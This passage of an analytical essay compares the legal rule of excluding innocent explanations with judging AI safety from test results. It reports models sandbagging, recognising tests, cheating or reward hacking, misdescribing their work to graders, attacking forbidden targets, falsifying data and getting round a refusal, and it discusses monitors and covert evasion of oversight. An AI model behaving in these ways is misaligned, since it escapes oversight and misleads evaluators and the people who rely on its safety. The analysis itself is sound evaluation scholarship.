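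Jellema therefore treats the thoroughness of the search as one of four signs, along with how well the known explanations account for the facts, how good the evidence is, and how difficult the case is. *Coughlan* does badly on all four. The search was superficial, neither side's account was convincing, there was little physical evidence, and an explosion that destroys a house is hard to reconstruct. Jurors who applied his test would have had good reason to acquit even if nobody had mentioned gas or wiring. In *Nelson*, by contrast, the police didn't need a long search to be confident that they hadn't overlooked another driver, because of the money found on the two men.

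The signs have no fixed weights, and the quality of the known explanations must be judged with particular care. A complete and detailed account of guilt usually suggests that nothing is missing. But the people who produced it also decided what evidence to collect, and may have collected only what fitted. Alderson warned Hodge's jury about this habit. Such an account is therefore better evidence when the police seriously pursued other suspects than when they had one suspect from the first day.

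### The duty to investigate

The police have a reason to test the innocent explanations they know of, since an untested one may remain open at trial. *Holland* came close to making such testing a legal requirement in tax cases, but it helps only taxpayers who can offer leads. Under Jellema's argument, the police may also have to look for explanations that the accused never suggested and couldn't have known about.

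Jellema does not decide who should bear this burden. He suggests that the prosecution could have to prove that it considered all the relevant possibilities, or that the defence could have to raise the matter. Investigators could be responsible for making the list of possibilities good enough, or a judge could decide before trial whether the evidence is complete enough to go to a jury. He adds that all of these may apply.

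It would be unfair to leave the search for innocent explanations entirely to the defence. Coughlan could not have tested the remains of his house for petrol, and an accused person often doesn't know which inquiries the police abandoned. But the prosecution can't reasonably be required to prove that no explanation is missing, because nobody can prove that. It can show what the investigators looked for, how they looked, and why they ruled out each alternative. The defence can then point to a gap, such as a colleague in *Singh* whom nobody interviewed, and the jury can decide whether there might plausibly be an innocent explanation there.

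A judge who examines the search before trial may find the gap while the police can still interview the colleague or test the ashes. The result may strengthen the case against a guilty person as easily as it clears an innocent one. By the time jurors notice the gap, the evidence may be gone, and they can only decide whether to acquit.

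## What good behaviour in AI tests leaves unexplained

AI developers also have to judge conduct that nobody has witnessed. Before they release a model, they have to predict how it will behave in millions of future uses, largely from how it behaved in tests. A test transcript is direct evidence of what the model did in the test, but only circumstantial evidence of what it will do in use. As with Hodge's buried money, somebody has to ask what else could explain the model's behaviour in the test.

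Suppose a model does nothing harmful in a long series of tests. There are at least six possible explanations:

1. The model is disposed to behave well, and will do so in use.
2. It lacks the ability to do the harm.
3. It recognised the tests and behaved better because of that.
4. Its developer trained it on similar tests, and the good behaviour doesn't extend much beyond them.
5. It underperformed on purpose, so the testers underestimated what it could do.
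6. The tests missed the conditions in which it would do harm.

A good disposition is the only fully reassuring explanation for good behaviour in a test. Inability is reassuring until someone improves the model or gives it better tools. The other explanations are all compatible with a model that is already dangerous, and several can be true at once.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no harmful act. If the model does harm in a proportion *p* of such runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. If the rate were higher, testers would see a harmful act in at least 95% of such 1,000-run tests, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. They can estimate this limit quickly by dividing three by the number of runs.

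A rate of 0.3% is still high for a product that people use a million times, since it would mean about 3,000 harmful acts. The testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The limit also holds only for situations like those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, gives an example. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs alone would put the rate below about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate observed without the explanation.

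A different calculation shows how far a pass should reduce a suspicion. Suppose the testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would always pass their test. If a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time, the probability that this one is dangerous after a pass is:

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.95%

They have learned almost nothing from the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the suspicion to about 0.5%. The transcripts could be identical in the two cases, but the cases differ in how well the rival explanations predict them.

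More tests help only if they could catch a dangerous model that the earlier ones missed. Suppose half of all dangerous models would recognise any test of this kind and pass it, while the other half would pass each test 10% of the time. One pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 2.8%, but further passes cannot bring it below about 2.6%. The passes could all have the same cause, the model recognising the tests, just as the paint and the fingerprints could both be explained by the man having worked at the boatyard. If testers could show that the model had not recognised the test, a single pass would lower the probability to 0.5%.

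### Inability and restraint

A model that can't do something harmful looks the same in a test as one that won't. To tell them apart, testers measure the ability separately, usually with the safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, did this in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It built a simulated business network with no deliberate weaknesses and had GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra try to break in. Both succeeded. If either model leaves a much easier target alone in another test, inability is unlikely to be the reason.

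In one such test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. Reaching the forbidden target took about as much skill as some of the easier exercises, so restraint explains the result better than inability does. That restraint may not last outside the test, and OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in unusually difficult exercises provide limited evidence about other tasks.

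Sometimes a model's apparent restraint comes from the filters around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different safeguards. Every version with the full production safeguards refused a set of requests for help in evading biological screening, but when OpenAI switched off the filters, an early version rarely refused. Somebody who had tested only the finished product would have attributed the filters' effect to the model. The difference matters if the filters fail or somebody removes them.

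After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without those filters. That is an improvement, but by then OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, so the new refusals are stronger evidence of how the model handles those requests than of how it handles others.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is the explanation that has worried testers most in 2026. The simplest way to look for it is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often, and because Apollo had only three days for its tests, Apollo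 concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of Astra's alignment or misalignment.

OpenAI tried to make a test that was harder to recognise. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had the new model continue from there. Another AI model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra also showed more awareness that it was being tested, doing so in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. Perhaps Astra behaved better because it noticed the test more often.

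OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement by leaving out every task in which either model had shown that awareness in its reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that stated awareness does not account for the improvement, though unstated awareness could still account for some of it. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's did, so the absence of any mention of testing is also weaker evidence that Astra was unaware of it.

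A related measure is how often a model does what OpenAI calls metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task. The system card also compares the two models on this measure, but only for three tests, according to a critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. Sol metagamed more often than Astra in two of them, but three tests are too few to show whether metagaming explains Astra's better record.

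Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, this method suggested that Claude Mythos Preview considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

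These percentages are no basis for ranking the companies' models, because Apollo counted written remarks and Anthropic's judge looked for an effect on a choice. They also don't show what effect awareness had. The main complaint in cheema's post, which is fair, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Even awareness in 43% of transcripts would matter little if the model behaved the same way regardless, while 5% could matter a great deal if those were the only transcripts in which it had a chance to do serious harm.

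To estimate the effect, a tester has to change what the model believes about the test and keep everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) did this on a small scale. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a setting that allowed it to, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

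The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one setting, and the added sentence may have worked partly as a reminder to follow the rules. But the fall is large, and it bears on cheema's question because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Fable 5.2 worked out for itself that a setting was a benchmark, testers might measure something near 7% rather than 34%.

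*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes a more direct method that Anthropic has used. Researchers find the internal activity that goes with awareness of a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the model behaves just as well, recognising the test is probably not the reason for its good record. If it behaves worse, recognising the test may have been part of the reason, or the intervention may have damaged something else, so the researchers also need to suppress unrelated activity to the same extent and compare the results.

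### Training on similar tests

Developers use safety training to teach models to avoid the misbehaviour that tests are designed to detect, so a test is less informative when it closely resembles that training. Similarly, a student who has practised on last year's exam papers may do well on this year's without understanding the subject.

One remedy is to write the test after training has finished, so that the model can't have practised on it. OpenAI did this twice for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, a second AI model had just refused to let the tested model run a risky command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an error denying it access. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. However, OpenAI designed both the training and the tests, and may have overlooked the same things in each.

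Outside testers are more likely to think of something different. AISI based a new test on recent incidents in which AI models, asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, attacked real targets that were out of bounds. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's test with the forbidden target, Sol had behaved worse than Astra.

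AISI found that Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both of these figures and OpenAI's zero could be accurate. The simplest explanation is that Astra's restraint depends heavily on how clearly the instructions set the boundary. A developer who had tested only with clear boundaries would have been far too confident in its restraint.

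The bad behaviour has a rival explanation too. AISI used other AI models to simulate everything, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI takes this possibility seriously but has a good reason not to rely on it. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated, before acting, that parts of a real environment were simulated. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much such beliefs affect behaviour.

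### Underperforming on purpose

Deliberate underperformance in a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, can explain only a low score. A model that fails to break into AISI's hardest network might be unable to or might not have tried, but a model that succeeds can't have been hiding its ability to do so.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform (or "sandbag"), could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. AISI also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found none. Still, a developer can't exclude sandbagging just because a monitor raised no alarm, since the monitor may have missed it. OpenAI adds that it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether poor work is deliberate.

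A low score is suspicious if the model does well on closely related tasks, or if weaker models from the same developer did better. Testers can also train the model further, rewarding it for success. If the model lacks the skill, it should improve gradually, while if it has been holding back, it may improve almost at once. A sudden improvement would not prove that the low score was deliberate, because the model might have misunderstood the task. But if thorough training of this kind barely raises the score, inability is a much better explanation than deliberate underperformance.

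### A cheating rate of 0.8%

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra looks very honest in these results, cheating in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

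The result for GPT-6.2 Astra rules out habitual cheating that the test can detect on tasks like these. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, though it may have trained on similar ones.

An average cheating rate can hide a high rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Five clean runs are weak evidence about a variant, because a model that cheated on it 45% of the time would still produce five clean runs about one time in twenty. The 25 scenarios together are much stronger evidence of the model's general habits, but only to the extent that they resemble the tasks it will be given in use.

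Recognising tests could also widen the gap between models' measured cheating rates. Suppose two models both cheat in 10% of runs when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If one recognises 20% of the tests and the other 92%, their measured rates will be 8% and 0.8%, as far apart as those of Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. The recognition figures are invented, and a real difference in honesty may be the better explanation. Gray Swan could investigate by varying how much each scenario looks like a test and checking whether the gap remains.

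A low rate may also mean that nobody noticed the cheating. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the figures as lower limits, because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its counts, even though people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported. The blogger peralice nearly missed cheating by Fable 5.2, because its explanations made it seem that the automatic graders had accused it wrongly. A closer look showed that it had misdescribed its own solutions.

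*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable for those opportunities, but it can't include kinds of cheating that the designers never thought of. Unconceived alternatives cause the same difficulty for juries.

### Conditions that the tests missed

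Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating on such tasks as a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but the absence of cheating on these tasks is weaker evidence that a model won't cheat elsewhere. A model that doesn't cheat when it has little to gain may still cheat when an honest attempt keeps failing.

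The test set-up matters as well. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in its usual set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. But METR believes the prompts built into a set-up also affect the rate, so even an accurate count describes the model's behaviour in a particular set-up.

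The behaviour of other agents makes an even larger difference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

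A developer who tested each agent alone would have seen the low rate and found no evidence in the transcripts that a teammate could change it. If people will use the agents in groups, the only way to exclude this explanation is to test them in groups. The same is true of any other difference between the tests and real use, such as longer tasks, new tools or vaguer instructions.

Experience outside the planned tests can reveal such conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

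Tests can also be made more like real use, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study published by OpenAI, compared forecasts with what happened after release. The rates of 13 kinds of misbehaviour had changed by more than half, and simulations that replayed old conversations correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so for only seven, about as good as chance. Replaying old conversations is therefore a much better guide to ordinary misbehaviour than collecting hard cases. It is a poorer guide to behaviour in situations that no user has yet created.

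## Whether AI safety evidence should have to exclude every plausible danger

Developers can't test a model in every situation its users will create, so some dangerous explanation of its good record always remains possible. They have to decide which explanations they may leave open when they release it. A strict standard, modelled on Hodge's rule, would be:

> A developer may release a model for a stated use only if the evidence rules out every plausible dangerous explanation of the model's test results.

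An explanation is dangerous if, were it true, the model would do serious harm in that use. It is plausible if it rests on logic and experience applied to the evidence or to gaps in it, which is roughly the test for juries in *Villaroman*. The evidence includes what the developer knows about the safeguards around the model, and the developer must consider all of it together.

Nobody appears to have proposed Hodge's rule as a standard for AI, so the comparison is only an analogy. It fails in several respects, though some of the differences make the standard easier to defend.

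### What changes outside a courtroom

Doubt about Hodge's guilt protected Hodge, whereas doubt about a model's safety protects the public by blocking its release. In both cases the burden falls on whoever wants to take a step that could be a terrible mistake. But courts accept wrongful acquittals partly because of what a state owes a person it accuses, while a developer's burden has to rest instead on how much harm the model could do. Courts apply the same standard of proof to petty theft as to murder, but it would be odd to demand equal proof of safety for a model that suggests recipes and one that runs a power station.

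An acquittal is also usually final, but a developer who fails to exclude a danger can run better tests and try again. A mistaken refusal may therefore cause only a delay.

Whether Hodge killed the woman is a yes-or-no question about a past event, so the true answer can't change. A model may behave well 99,999 times and do harm the next time, so "dangerous" has to mean harmful often enough to matter in the stated use, and somebody has to decide how often that is. Whether a model is dangerous can also change after release, as users bring new tasks and developers add new tools, so a clearance that was correct when it was given can go out of date.

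Developers have a large advantage over courts because they can run a model again with one thing changed, such as a sentence telling it that it is in a test. A court could not send Hodge back to the lane to see what he would do. Developers may be able to settle in a week a question that a jury would have to leave open.

The most worrying difference is that there may be nobody whose job is to propose alternative explanations, as defence counsel does at a trial. A developer reviewing its own model may write the tests, choose which results matter, argue that the model is safe and decide to release it. Alderson's warning about people who bend facts to fit a theory applies strongly here, because the developer has a theory that its model is safe and a commercial reason to believe it.

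### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to make a safety case before anyone uses a system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, an early proposal to use them for AI, Clymer and colleagues (2024) complained that people had asked developers for evidence of safety without specifying what that evidence should look like. One of their examples was a proposed California bill under which developers would make a determination that "excludes hazardous capabilities".

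That wording resembles Hodge's rule, but it would require developers to exclude hazardous capabilities, and a model that has them might still be safe for many uses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can break into a simulated business network, so its developer could not honestly exclude that capability. Clymer and colleagues allowed for such models by describing four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

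Later in 2024, researchers worked out similar arguments about scheming, in which a model hides its own aims from its developer. They distinguished a model that can't scheme from one that can scheme but can't do serious harm. A developer who relies on inability or strong controls can therefore meet the strict standard without knowing whether the model is well disposed. If a model can read only one file and everything it writes goes to a human editor, its hidden aims may not matter much.

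The harder cases involve models too capable for people to judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers having a second, equally capable model point out flaws in the first one's work. The second model would act as opposing counsel, but the paper presents the idea as a sketch and sets out the assumptions it would need.

In the same year, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not think these general points were "sufficient on their own", so it also examined each of the main routes to harm.

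### Arguing by removing doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, pointed out that engineers had no agreed way to say how much confidence a safety case deserves. They proposed listing the reasons for doubting a claim and trying to eliminate each, which is close to Wills's procedure for circumstantial evidence. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sets out this method at greater length. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

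Engineers call such reasons defeaters, and they come in three kinds. Suppose a developer claims that a model managing shared storage will not delete files that other people need. The claim is false if the model has already deleted one. The evidence is wrong if the monitor that counts deletions missed some. And even if the count is right, the claim doesn't follow from it if all the data came from trials that the model recognised as tests. Alderson's direction deals mainly with this last kind of doubt. Eliminative argumentation, as the method is now called, also covers the other two, much as Pardo and Allen would have jurors look for other explanations of a witness's testimony.

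BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company uses the method. Because people tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to prove, the company has an engineer argue that the system is *unsafe* and record every doubt about it, then tries to eliminate the doubts. This is a sensible way to make up for the absence of defence counsel, who would raise such doubts at a trial. But an engineer who wants the product to ship may still argue half-heartedly, and the account is the company's own description of its practice.

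The method shares two weaknesses with juries. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the identified doubts have been eliminated. By that count, removing nine doubts out of ten gives the same score whether the remaining one concerns a spelling mistake or a model that can detect when it is being tested. The argument is also supposed to identify every source of doubt, but nobody can tell from reading a list whether it is complete.

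### Anthropic's list of dangers

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applied a similar method to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff were already using heavily. It listed five ways training could have produced a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, and answered each.

| How the danger could have arisen | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
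| Training rewarded the harmful behaviour itself | Checks of training tasks and data should show signs of it |
| Training rewarded a lesser fault, which led to a worse one | The same checks should show signs of the lesser fault |
| The model learned harmful behaviour early, and later training failed to remove it | It would probably appear only in some contexts, without any strategy behind it |
| Examples that looked harmless one by one added up to a bad habit | The same answer |
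| The model conceals its aims and behaves well on purpose | It would probably leave some detectable signs |

The first two answers depend on checks that Anthropic admitted had missed some faulty training tasks. The last danger is the hardest to exclude, because a model that posed it would show the same good behaviour as a well-disposed one. Anthropic conceded that a model might decide it could not risk discovery and do nothing noticeable for many months, so its clean record "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment".

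Anthropic relied partly on earlier models to answer this. It thought those models were too weak to hide dangerous goals reliably, and their use had produced no warning signs. This suggested that its way of making models didn't tend to produce such goals. The evidence is a little like that in the prison yard, because it is more about the model's group than the model itself. Anthropic gave it less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than earlier releases. The company also took some reassurance from a limited examination of recent models' internal activity, which is a better kind of evidence.

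### The August report and its central claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. By then the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low". It considered eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, a model copying itself out of the company's control, and interference with government decisions.

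The company broke the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity. That is true, but it may not be useful unless somebody can measure the factors. It can also mislead, because the first and last factors have a common cause. Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. A model with those capabilities would be more likely both to have undetected aims and to get past the safeguards.

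Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is good at hiding. If it is, the chance of dangerous aims is 20% and the safeguards would fail half the time. If it isn't, both figures are 1%. The risk that the model has dangerous aims and the safeguards fail is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1%. Multiplying the average chance of dangerous aims (2.9%) by the average failure rate of the safeguards (5.9%) gives only about 0.17%, roughly a sixth of the correct figure. Anthropic used words such as "low" instead of numbers, but the same mistake is possible with words. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

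### Whether anyone would have noticed

Much of the August argument rests on the inference that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a test of that inference. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It then discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for METR.

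Mowshowitz fairly objects that Anthropic had noticed none of this until events at OpenAI, a rival developer, prompted a large review. The models weren't hiding anything. Anthropic overlooked the incidents because it hadn't looked properly, just as nobody had looked for petrol in the remains of Coughlan's house. Its later and much wider search of about 481 million transcripts is far better evidence, and it found the same four incidents and no others as bad. Finding all four again suggests that the search could detect incidents of this kind, though the searchers already knew what those four looked like.

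AISI had reported another incident ten days before the August report appeared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic did not publish its assessment of those transcripts until late October. A developer applying the strict standard would have had to study the transcripts before rating the model, because it would have little reason to be confident while leaving a gap in the evidence that it could easily fill.

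### What the reviewers found

Anthropic's main stated concerns were that covert capabilities or evaluation awareness might be greater than it believed, that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly in larger models, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Under the strict standard, each of these would prevent clearance for any use where it could plausibly lead to serious harm. Anthropic treated them as reasons for uncertainty and still judged the risk to be low.

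It also claimed that its list of eight routes was sufficient. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but disputes that it is sufficient, because preparing for eight dangers teaches a company little about how it would cope with one it didn't foresee. Under Jellema's test for juries, the bare possibility of a ninth route is no reason to withhold clearance, but the break-ins give a specific reason to suspect that something is missing. They resulted from a configuration mistake during an ordinary test, and most people wouldn't imagine an AI catastrophe beginning that way.

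Outside reviewers have supplied some of the missing opposition. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with a report from February, pointed out that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models were scoring so highly on the company's best research tasks that the tasks could no longer measure progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

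The review of the misalignment section was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but accepted that the risk was low. Their agreement is some evidence of low risk, but they could not test the case properly, just as a defence lawyer could not after seeing only the prosecution's summary of the evidence.

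Anthropic also had Claude review the report. Mowshowitz says Claude's review raised the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may shape its models to fit the measurement. That was a good point, but a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. For example, it is hard to say what result would contradict a claim that risk is "low". A claim to have excluded a specific danger is easier to check. If a developer claims to have excluded the possibility that a model recognised it was being tested, the developer has to name the experiment, and an outsider can then ask whether a model that did recognise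 its tests would have failed it.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for the strict standard is that a lower one lets developers rely on evidence that a dangerous model would also produce. Suppose the rule for release requires 95% confidence that a model is safe, and a developer is already that confident before testing it. Even if nearly every dangerous model would also pass the tests, the developer could publish the results as its reason for release, although almost all of its confidence predated them.

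Requiring exclusion would make such tests almost worthless to the developer, who would have to design one that a dangerous model would probably fail.

### The objection that no model could pass

Critics of the standard can reply that a sufficiently capable model could behave well until it was sure nobody was testing it. No amount of good behaviour excludes that explanation. It is only speculation for a weak model, which couldn't keep up the act. But it becomes more plausible as models improve, and the figures cheema reported suggest that awareness of being tested already shapes many of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. If the standard applied to every use, it might keep the best models from doing even simple work under supervision, which would be absurd.

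Requiring developers to exclude every plausible danger could also reward people for imagining threats. A developer may need months to exclude a frightening explanation that a critic invented with little effort. Courts limit this problem by ignoring speculation, and a regulator could require critics to point to an ability of the system, an incident or a gap in the tests. But critics outside the company often can't see the evidence they would need, so this requirement would be fair only if the developer gave independent reviewers enough access to find it.

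Delay has drawbacks too. An unreleased model can't help anyone, and a less careful company may release a similar one anyway. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's current safety policy abandons its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it can't provide enough assurance. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility and argues that the company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its own models are among the best. He may be right about influence, but every developer can argue that its rivals would release a dangerous model if it didn't, and then all of them may release one. Without some commitment to slow or stop on its own, a developer can fail its own safety standard and continue anyway.

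### Scaling exclusion to the harm

A more workable rule would make the required proof depend on the use. The worse the harm an explanation predicts, the lower the probability at which the developer must exclude it. Suppose a month of further tests would settle whether an explanation is true, but the delay would cost users £2 million in lost benefits. The tests are worth running if the explanation's probability is above 20% when it predicts £10 million of damage, or above 0.01% when it predicts £20 billion.

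Taken alone, this calculation makes the problem of imagined threats worse, because anyone can justify more tests by inventing a larger catastrophe. An explanation should therefore have to be plausible before anyone multiplies its probability by the harm. The developer must also add up the explanations that remain, since many small risks can amount to a large one. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1% when the danger is a model that hides its aims, so for the gravest harms the rule has to specify what kind of evidence is good enough.

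One model might have three uses. In the first, it drafts replies to customers, and staff read each one before sending it. The developer should exclude frequent bad drafts, but can leave open whether the model recognises tests, because staff would prevent most of the harm. In the second, it changes a company's software under automatic monitoring. The developer should now vary whether the model believes it is in a test, and measure how often the monitoring misses sabotage. In the third, it helps train its successor with little human review. Good behaviour can't exclude concealed aims in this case, so the developer would need strong evidence from inside the model, or controls that would work even if the model were hostile. Independent reviewers with full access should also have tried to find a danger missing from the list.

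This resembles the rising standards of proof in Gardiner's account. Anthropic's August rating may well have been right, and the reviewers thought it was. But for work on safety research with little supervision, the rule would also have required Anthropic to study the AISI transcripts first and to give METR more than the report.

A court must either convict or acquit, but a developer that can't exclude a danger can release a model for a narrower use, keep a person in charge of the risky steps, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, gives up all three options. It has in effect cleared the model for every use, so before publishing it should have to exclude the dangers of the most harmful use.
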